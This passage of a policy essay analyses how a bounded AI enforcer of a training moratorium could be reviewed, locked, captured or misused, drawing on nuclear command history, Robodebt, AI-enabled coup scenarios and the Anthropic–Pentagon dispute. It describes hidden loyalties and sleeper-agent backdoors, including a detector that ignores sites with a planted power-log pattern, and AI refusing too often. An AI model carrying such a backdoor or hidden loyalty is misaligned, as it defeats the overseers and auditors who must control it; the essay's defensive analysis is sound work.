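To compare this with the other arrangements, suppose that reviewers keep up with the alarms and decide each case within two days. A fifth of the breaches, and a fifth of the false alarms, come from sites large enough to finish a banned run in less than two days. Under the veto window, reviewers reach half the alarms before it closes, and the window is too long to stop the fast runs. These numbers are invented too.

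| Arrangement | Breaches stopped | Innocent sites sanctioned per day | Innocent sites held per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each sanction | 71% | 1 | 0 |
| Advance approval for large sites, individual approval for the rest | 91% | 3 | 0 |
| Veto window | 75% | 5 or 6 | 0 |
| Immediate sanction, review afterwards | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Automatic hold at every site, then a human decision | 89% | 1 | 10 |
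| Automatic hold at large sites, individual approval for the rest | 89% | 1 | 2 |

The hold stops far more breaches than individual approval without sanctioning any more innocent sites. Using it only at large sites gives the same protection and inconveniences two innocent owners a day instead of ten. Compared with individual approval alone, it stops one more breach for about every eleven innocent sites it holds.

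A hold isn't always the best choice. If no breach can finish before reviewers act, individual approval also stops 89% of breaches, and holds only add a nuisance. If a missed breach is more than about 91 times as bad as a wrongful sanction, immediate sanctions are better, even though most of them hit innocent sites. A hold is also unsuitable for a site that can't wait, such as a hospital. Holds also depend on an early alarm. With one check a day, a six-hour run that starts at a random time has a 75% chance of finishing before the next check, so large sites need continuous monitoring.

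The designer must also choose what happens when the reviewers run out of time. If holds continue by default, a backlog turns them into sanctions nobody approved. If they lapse by default, a violator can flood the reviewers with false alarms and wait for the hold to expire. Lapsing still seems the better default, because it gives the control holders a reason to pay for enough reviewers. An agency whose holds never expire can leave innocent owners waiting without facing any consequences.

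### Whether reviewers really check

The example so far assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time whatever the machine tells them, which is generous. In the same example, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 91% of the time but stop no breaches, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge reviewers. Supervisors could mix test cases with known answers into the real ones, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto the X-rays of passengers' bags.

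Reviewers can also fail by accepting the AI's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%, so experience didn't protect them very well. If the enforcer's reviewers behaved like the most experienced group, they would approve five or six false alarms a day, and the share of sanctions that were right would rise only from 9% to about 13%. This is only a rough comparison, because grading a scan is a different task from judging a training run.

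Other experiments have found the opposite error. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave them too little weight. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

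These findings suggest that a reviewer who looks at the same satellite image and power record as the enforcer may add little, since the enforcer is probably better at reading them. A reviewer who can visit the site, question the staff or compare the purchase records can gather evidence that the enforcer lacks. Such a review takes days, which is another reason to stop a fast run before the review begins. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, boredom and fading skills among the ways human control fails, and add that pointing to a human in the loop isn't enough for a developer to establish meaningful supervision.

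### Always and never

American governments had to reconcile speed with approval when they decided who could fire nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers describe the problem in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Political leaders demanded that the weapons always be available, even after a surprise attack, and never go off by accident or without proper authority. These demands conflict, since anything that makes a weapon easier to fire in an emergency also makes it easier to fire by mistake. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, for unusually strict civilian control, which can make the other two harder to meet. A bounded enforcer raises all three problems because it has to stop real breaches, spare innocent sites and remain under its control holders' direction.

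One American approach was to approve classes of action in advance. President Eisenhower's instructions of the late 1950s authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time to reach him. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, as many as seven senior commanders had some authority of this kind. Feaver and Geers see advantages in this approach because an enemy couldn't prevent a nuclear response by killing the president, the commanders would be acting on lawful orders, and the president could make those orders as narrow as he liked.

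Writing good orders proved difficult. In 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers reviewed the standing orders for a crisis in which the president was dead or missing. In some situations, the orders called for all-out nuclear retaliation against both the Soviet Union and China. The advisers recommended letting commanders direct the response at only one of them. Commanders could also have plans of their own. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack.

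Feaver and Geers identify a more basic weakness: a commander with authority to act alone will always be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. An enforcer with advance approval would create the same problem, because the people who run the power switches would see a valid instruction and could not tell whether the facts behind it were true. Arceneaux, who also studies nuclear command, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate such authority early in a crisis.

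Feaver and Geers think the case for advance approval is stronger for defensive action. A defensive missile has only a short time to work, and a mistaken launch is less likely to start a war. The same is true of computer networks, where a defender can isolate malicious code without knowing who sent it, while a counterattack takes planning and some certainty about the culprit. The automatic hold has the same advantage, since the enforcer can pause a suspicious run before anyone knows who ordered it.

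### The locks on the bombs

Another American answer was to put locks on the weapons. Around 1960, inspectors from Washington visited bases in Europe where allied aircraft stood ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At some bases, the only visible sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. A rule required more than one person to fire the Jupiter missiles in Italy. In a 1961 hearing recorded in the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013), Congressman Chet Holifield dismissed that rule as a charade, because the Italians needed only to hit the American officer with a blackjack to get his key.

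A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, and the people guarding the weapon can't arm it until somebody sends them the code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces, in The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, distinguished four things that a lock might do:

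- stop a single deranged person;
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis;
- make a captured weapon useless.

Wiesner thought the last of these would need weapons that destroyed themselves if anybody tried to bypass the lock. Later designs partly did this, using a mechanism that permanently disabled the weapon after tampering or too many wrong codes.

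The locks eased the always/never problem by separating possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. Commanders could spread their weapons out, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without spreading the power to fire them. But the weapons now couldn't be fired if the code didn't arrive. Wiesner replied that leaders could restore the old state of readiness by releasing the code to the American custodian in the field. They could thus require approval for each use in quiet times and give it in advance when war seemed close. An enforcer's control holders could do the same with the keys to its sanctions, though they would need to change the keys after the emergency.

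The armed forces resisted the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. Engineers changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link to make it sound less restrictive. Officers also worried that hurriedly installed locks would make the weapons unreliable, but Wiesner thought this unlikely with such simple equipment. The military came to accept them partly because the locks let it disperse weapons more freely, but as late as 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

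The Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, had a similar lock. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon denied this to Congress. Blair's evidence is stronger. He cites a 1973 manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the panel, and a launch checklist with no step for entering a code. He also quotes the Strategic Air Command's own history, which describes a programme to remove the code from the launch centres, so the crews had the code with them whatever the digits were.

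The change came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would be on alert more often, so in return the command was willing to let one of the two people on duty sleep. It therefore needed a lock that the other couldn't open alone. For about fifteen years, anyone reading a description of the system would have learned that launching a missile required a code, but not that the code provided no protection. Inspectors of an AI enforcer should therefore ask its operators to try to impose a sanction without approval and see whether they succeed.

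### Robodebt

Locks and approvals are of little use if the rule behind each decision is wrong, as it was in Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software was far simpler than an AI enforcer, but it detected supposed breaches, judged them and issued demands for money. The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran, under several names, until late 2019.

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and compared the result with those reports. If the figures didn't match, it automatically raised a debt. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Her average is A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to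 have hidden A$500 in each of the thirteen fortnights she was on benefits. Averaging assumes steady earnings, which many people who need benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, made the same point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies each year, according to the account reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They spoke to the recipient, examined the file and used their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, according to the Commission's description reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, the department treated the tax data as its primary source and could raise a debt without confirming the figures with anyone. It sent recipients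 an income figure, and those who couldn't disprove it faced a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. This was in effect a veto window in which only the recipient could object, and many no longer had the payslips they needed to do so.

The department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission. Information Age, however, reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

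The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but that the government kept using averaged income alone to raise debts until November 2019. Karen Harfield, a senior official, told the Commission she knew by about September 2016 that the department was averaging more people's incomes than it had planned (The New Daily, *Robodebt inquiry probes department role*, 2022). The former prime minister, Scott Morrison, said he wasn't privy to the discussions in which departments had flagged the scheme as unlawful. Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, wrote in her preface that there seemed to have been remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

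Legal review was slow for a different reason. Each decision by the tribunal that hears welfare appeals settled only one person's debt. The department could decline to appeal a loss and keep averaging everyone else's income, so no higher court had to rule on the method until somebody sued. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging and several oversight agencies held inquiries, but the scheme carried on. The Federal Court ruled the method unlawful in 2019, more than four years after the pilot began. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

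A debt is about as reversible as a sanction can be, because the money can be refunded, but the refunds came too late for some people. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The investigation of officials took even longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, came out eleven years after the pilot.

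Individual appeals are a weak defence against an error that affects every case, even if reviewers decide each appeal correctly. An enforcer's mandate could make approval of a whole class of sanctions lapse once reviewers have overturned a stated share of them, say one in twenty. Officials would then have to justify the method before using it again. Since many wrongly accused people never appeal, reviewers should also investigate a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone has complained.

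## How the enforcer could be captured or misused

Reviewers can overturn a bad sanction only while whoever commands the enforcer accepts their decisions. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, the political scientist Barry Weingast studied the same problem in governments. A state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. Weingast's answer is limited government, in which institutions credibly commit the state to honouring economic and political rights. He argues that federalism, which splits power between central and local authorities, played a critical part in limiting government in England and the United States.

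A commitment is credible if breaking it would have bad consequences for the ruler, and many of those consequences come from the people who would have to carry out the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president needs 100 officers to seize the opposition's offices, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops the operation. The order would succeed only 0.6% of the time. If 100 copies of one AI system replaced the officers, and all the copies reached the same decision, the order would succeed 95% of the time, even though each copy is as likely to refuse as each officer was. The 0.6% figure is too low because real officers influence one another and a single refusal seldom stops a coup. Still, needing many people to carry out an order protects the public even when most of them are obedient.

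An obedient enforcer removes this protection. Its restraint depends entirely on whoever commands it, who can order it to disable a rival's data centres as easily as a smuggler's. Outsiders also can't push back, as society does in the narrow corridor, if the enforcer is stronger than all of them.

### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Two of the three routes also require governments or armies to have deployed such AI. An AI leviathan would probably meet both conditions, so the scenarios apply better to it than to any government today.

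In the first route, a leader replaces human staff with AI that is loyal only to him. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can desert or go on strike. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since many people will push for systems that obey the law, but it worries that this pressure won't be enough. In one of its scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

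The director of an enforcement agency might replace its inspectors with AI agents, then tell them to skip a friendly country's data centres. A human inspector given that instruction could go to the press, but the AI agents would obey.

Developers could also build in a hidden loyalty, so that the AI appears to serve the public while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the greatest risk comes from leaders within AI projects. A chief executive with an obedient AI research staff could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, until one ran military systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models whose aims stay hidden until they can act on them. These demonstrations show that such models can exist, but not that a company could hide a secret loyalty from a buyer determined to find it.

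In an enforcer, the hidden loyalty could be very small. A detector might work perfectly except that it ignores any site whose power log contains a particular pattern, which its maker adds to the logs of his own data centres. Ordinary accuracy tests would rarely reveal this. If the pattern appears in one of every million test cases, auditors who try 10,000 cases have a 1% chance of encountering it, and they need about three million for a 95% chance. If the maker chose a pattern as unlikely as a long password, no realistic amount of random testing would find it. Auditors would have to study the model itself, its training data and its training code, as Forethought recommends. They could also run a second detector from an unrelated developer and investigate every disagreement.

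The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. People with sole use of those copies could design new weapons or hack into an army's existing robots. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest from intervening.

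A moratorium could create this exclusivity by design. If the enforcer has to be stronger than any AI that the ban allows, nobody else will have comparable AI to resist its control holders with. A weaker enforcer could have the same effect if it can switch off other people's chips. Of the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips, only about a million are hard to trace. Suppose a captor owns 500,000 chips, about 2.5% of the total, and the enforcer can switch off every traceable chip. If he spares only his own, his share of the working chips rises to about a third without his having to build anything.

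Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, and to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. An AI leviathan is about as centralised as a project can be, so its advocates must rely on that exception. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards while seizing power. It expects some to survive, such as government oversight and terms of service with technical enforcement, because no leader could remove them without help. The best time to install safeguards is before anyone knows who will be in command, when even ambitious politicians have reason to want protection from each other.

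### Dependence on one company

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that a company could gain power over governments without a coup if those governments needed its AI to protect them. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, defenders will need AI to find software flaws before attackers exploit them, to spot automated fraud, and eventually to stop hostile drones.

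So far the leading companies are within a few months of each other, and customers can switch between them. But if AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of the same length would matter much more. At ten times the present pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The police and the army might then have no defense against the leading company's AI except that same AI. If it obeyed the company's chief executive instead of the usual chain of command, he would in effect have agents throughout the state.

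A government depends less on an AI company if it holds its own copy of the AI. Anthropic supplies a version of its Claude models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the military's systems. A government in that position needs the company's goodwill only for the next model. It is still exposed to any hidden loyalty in its current copy, and that copy will fall behind if attackers keep improving theirs. An effective moratorium would slow the attackers down, so an enforcer's AI might stay adequate for longer than an ordinary army's.

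Governments also have physical power over companies. They can arrest executives, take over data centres and cut off the electricity. A company could resist only if its AI had already given it weapons that threatened the army, which Cotra thinks plausible if progress is fast enough. This would require a very large jump in the AI's abilities that the government either missed or failed to act on.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September on the American military's move to other suppliers, about six months after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. It is mildly reassuring that a large military could replace an important supplier, but it could do so only because rivals sold usable substitutes, and the change took months. If an enforcer's AI stopped working at the start of a seven-month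 changeover, a violator with 1,000 hidden chips would have time for about ten banned training runs of three weeks each.

Cotra suggests legally requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law, not the company. A third party would have to verify compliance with both requirements. Selling the model makes sense for general-purpose AI but could ruin an enforcer, because violators could buy it and practise until they could evade detection. She also considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but notes that a closer race leaves less time for safety work.

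### Lawful holders who make mistakes

Someone who lawfully controls the enforcer can do as much harm as someone who captures it, without breaking any rule. In the conversation with Dean Ball, Mounk called it very scary that an American president can destroy much of the world within 20 minutes, at his whim. He added that nuclear weapons aren't much use for watching or manipulating people at home, whereas AI is useful for both. An enforcer would therefore give its lawful holders many more chances for misuse than nuclear weapons do, most of them far less dramatic than a war.

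In a crisis, the control holders may mistakenly give an order that nobody can reverse. Suppose a state expels the inspectors, and the next morning its largest data centre starts drawing full power. The control holders' advisers think a banned run could finish within six hours. But the state may have expelled the inspectors over an unrelated quarrel, and the data centre may be running ordinary business software, such as a payroll system. If the control holders order an airstrike, they may start a war by mistake without having stolen a key or exceeded their authority.

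The holders can also misread the enforcer's reports. In the earlier example with 10,000 sites, the detector catches 99% of breaches but only 9% of its alarms are right, and a tired official may confuse the two figures. If a second system with the same error rates confirms an alarm using independent evidence, the probability that the alarm is right rises to 99%, but if it reads the same power log and makes the same errors, the probability stays at 9%. The two cases would look the same on the official's screen unless each report listed its evidence.

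The control holders could also mistakenly expand the enforcer's mandate too far through a series of small changes. Suppose they start by monitoring clusters of at least 10,000 chips and halve the limit every year because algorithms keep improving. After ten amendments, the limit is about ten chips. Each change seems modest, but perhaps nobody who voted for the last one would have accepted that limit at the start. The mandate could require officials to compare every proposal with both the original and current limits, and to justify the entire mandate again every few years.

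Safeguards against criminals mostly check identity and authority. Coded locks stop thieves, background checks keep out known criminals, and auditors compare an official's actions with what the rules allowed. An honest mistake by control holders acting within their powers would pass all of these checks. Even a threshold rule, which requires several control holders to approve an order, catches a mistake only if some of them disagree, and in a crisis they may all be relying on the same briefing.

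Safeguards against mistakes should make people re-examine the substance of an order. A second team could gather its own evidence and argue against the order, or the mandate could require a waiting period before any irreversible sanction. Both safeguards would also delay correct orders, so they are better suited to airstrikes than to power cuts, which are easier to reverse.

### An enforcer that refuses unlawful orders

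Human officers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and designers could try to build an enforcer that does the same. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes work, such as government, should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny. The threat of lawsuits is a weak substitute for this limit, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

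Older proposals involved translating laws into computer code, one rule at a time. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI progress has made this unnecessary. Models can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, and future agents could follow changes in the law and consult lawyers about hard cases. The agents would have their own legal duties under a broad set of laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect agents to obey the law by default, and they describe their proposal as only a first step.

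An enforcer has to be extremely reliable at refusing unlawful orders, because a captor can reword an order and try again. If it refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, a captor who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending his access after two refusals would help, as long as he doesn't control the suspensions.

Refusing too often is also dangerous. In the earlier example, an enforcer that imposed sanctions by itself stopped 94% of breaches, and deterrence required 90%. If it wrongly refused to act on more than about 4% of the breaches it would otherwise have stopped, deterrence would fail. A captor could also defeat the refusals by planting evidence of a banned run, so that an order to close the site looked lawful.

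Somebody also has to decide what the law means when lawyers disagree. If the enforcer decides, it judges its own powers, and one misreading affects every case. If it accepts the opinion of the agency's legal department, whoever appoints the lawyers controls the answer. Courts are more independent, but they are slow and can also disagree. An international enforcer would have even less guidance, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. A workable default would let the enforcer impose short, reversible holds in doubtful cases and make it wait for a court before doing anything else.

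A captor who controls the legislature or rules by decree can change the law, and a law-following enforcer will then obey him. To prevent this, designers could tie the enforcer to the mandate as it stood at deployment. But if nobody could ever amend the mandate, its errors would be permanent, which is the lock-in that a bounded leviathan is supposed to avoid. A two-year delay on amendments would be less rigid and still keep a new government from using powers it had just given itself.

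The delay could apply only to amendments that widen the enforcer's powers, so that people could correct an abuse at once. But an exemption also narrows the enforcer's powers, and a captor may want one for his own data centres. Exemptions for particular countries or companies would therefore need the delay as well.

### Consent from the legislature

To staff a new kind of policing with thousands of people, a government has to recruit them, persuade them to do the work, and usually ask the legislature for the money. With AI, it could avoid the persuasion and perhaps most of the cost. The legislature could restore some of this check on the executive by requiring it to get legislative consent before deploying AI in any major coercive role. Forethought recommends building technical expertise within the legislature as well as the executive. Without that expertise, consent would mean little because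 members would be approving a system that only its sponsors understood.

Legal limits on armies provide a precedent. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the Crown from keeping a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. A similar time limit would suit an enforcer, since permanent consent would leave later legislatures with no say over how later governments used it.

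The law would need a workable definition of a major deployment. The definition should probably cover any system that can impose a sanction on someone outside the government, or whose output would be officials' main reason for imposing one. A spending threshold would miss cheap software, and a count of the officials replaced would miss systems that do work no official had ever done. Replacing the model or rewriting its instructions should also require fresh consent. Otherwise the executive could win approval for a harmless detector and later install something else.

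Legislative approval is a much coarser check than the one it replaces, officials' ability to object to individual orders, because a legislature approves a whole system and may never learn how the executive uses it. If one party controls both branches, approval may be automatic. A worldwide enforcer would also have no world legislature to supervise it. Each participating state's legislature could vote before the state joined, but a small state that later withdrew its consent could hardly make the enforcer leave.

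### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the American government showed how hard it can be to agree on who sets the limits on an AI's use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human intervention. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

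On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

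The government mainly objected that a private company would have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, claimed that the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Lawfare reported that the government also feared undisclosed guardrails inside Anthropic's products. Such guardrails pose much the same problem for a buyer as a hidden loyalty, since ordinary tests may reveal neither.

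Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, explained to Mounk that the government can often buy personal data it could not lawfully collect itself, and that analysing the data doesn't count as surveillance under the relevant laws. "All lawful uses" could therefore include much of what most people would call surveillance. Anthropic also said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

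The government's objection would be strong in the case of an enforcer. A supplier that could decide which lawful orders the enforcer carried out would become an unelected control holder. But the government's alternative was to rely on the law alone, which is a weak limit where the law has gaps or the government can change it.

Anthropic's limits were also weaker than the dispute might suggest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If officials had ignored the limits, Anthropic might never have known. Someone who seized control of an AI enforcer would have even less reason to respect a contract.

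The same court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also held that the designation violated the statute, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. She noted that the department had kept negotiating with the company it portrayed as a saboteur, and that it could always have chosen another supplier.

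On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that this statute requires no hostile motive. The majority found it sufficient that Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malice.

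The majority relied partly on Anthropic's ability to influence the model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. In the California case, undisputed evidence showed that an update was an entirely new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before use. The buyer of an enforcer would want the same arrangement, because testing each replacement is the last chance to catch a change the supplier has made.

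Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. In a filing, 17 former officials argued that the department had announced its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards, and warned that AI companies could not maintain safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

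OpenAI says that its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department has accepted limits from one supplier that look similar to those it rejected from another, although the exact wording may matter a great deal. OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A statute would bind the department and every supplier, whereas contract limits last only until the two sides renegotiate.

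## Dividing the authority to command it

A contract or a statute limits an enforcer only if the people who command it respect the limit, so the number of them who must agree to an order matters. Under a threshold rule, an order takes effect only if at least k of the n control holders approve it. Any holder can act alone if k is 1, and every holder has a veto if k equals n.

The enforcer can apply the rule by checking the holders' digital signatures and counting them. Alternatively, designers can split a single key into shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a threshold of two, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point is compatible with every possible key. For a higher threshold k, the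 line is replaced by a curve that takes k points to determine. Combining the shares is dangerous, because whoever controls the machine that combines them gets the whole key.

### Capture and deadlock

A threshold rule fails through capture if a captor controls at least k holders, whether by bribery, threats or stolen keys. It fails through deadlock if fewer than k holders are available and willing when an order is needed. Suppose each holder has a probability p of being compromised and a probability u of being unavailable, and that what happens to one holder has no bearing on the others. Then:

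- probability of capture = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n
- probability of deadlock = Σ C(n, i) (1 − u)ⁱuⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. Each term in the first sum is the probability that exactly i holders are compromised, and each term in the second is the probability that exactly i are available. The table uses an invented example of seven holders, each with a 5% chance of being compromised and a 20% chance of being unavailable.

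| Holders who must approve (k) | Capture | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 42% |
| 7 | Almost nil | 79% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a capture is than a deadlock. Raising the threshold from three holders to four prevents one capture for every eight deadlocks it adds, and raising it from four to five prevents one for every 600 or so. Four is therefore the best choice if a capture is between about 8 and 600 times as bad as a deadlock. People who think one missed breach could kill everyone may put the ratio below 8 and prefer a threshold of three, while those who mainly fear a permanent tyranny will want a higher threshold.

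### Why independence matters more than numbers

The table's least realistic assumption is that no single event can compromise several holders. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that compromises all seven. For example, their devices might come from a supplier that built in a back door, or a dominant state might be able to give orders to all of them. At a threshold of four, the probability of capture then rises about fiftyfold, from 0.02% to about 1%. Raising the threshold barely helps, because the probability is still 1% even if all seven holders must agree.

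Adding holders doesn't help much either. With fifteen holders and a threshold of eight, separate compromises would lead to capture about 0.00002% of the time, roughly a thousandth of the figure for four out of seven. But with the shared event included, the total falls only from 1.02% to 1.00%. Keeping seven holders and halving the probability of the shared event would cut the total to 0.52%.

Partial links are almost as harmful. Suppose no event threatens all seven holders, but three of them answer to the same government. Anyone who controls that government then needs only one more holder. If the government and each of the other four holders have a 5% chance of being compromised, the probability of capture is 0.9%. If four of the seven answer to that government, the probability is 5%, and the other three holders add no protection.

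A designer should therefore ask, for every pair of holders, what could compromise both. Holders could come from rival alliances, use devices from different makers, and get their information from different sources. But several kinds of device take more work to audit than one, and truly independent holders will probably disagree more often, which makes deadlock more likely. It is also hard to know whether the precautions have worked, because years without an incident are weak evidence about an event with a 1% chance of happening.

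### Starting, stopping and amending

Starting an irreversible sanction should require many holders, but stopping one should require fewer, because the people with the best reason to stop it may be in the minority. If a captor controls four of the seven holders and every order needs four, the other three can do nothing. If any two holders can stop the enforcer, and each of the three honest holders is available 80% of the time, they can stop it about 90% of the time. In general, if a captor controls k of the n holders, the threshold for stopping must be at most n − k for the honest holders to be able to stop the enforcer.

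The stop also has to last. If four holders can restart the enforcer, the captor will restart it immediately. If restarting takes six, he will need help from two honest holders, but any two holders can then keep the enforcer off indefinitely.

That is dangerous because some people will want to turn it off for bad reasons. In the invented example, there is a 4.4% chance that at least two holders are compromised, and that figure doesn't count holders who are loyal to an ally. If two of the seven represent allies of a state that is running a banned training job, they can protect that state without anyone having bribed or threatened them. Outsiders could not tell their vote from an honest objection to a wrongful sanction.

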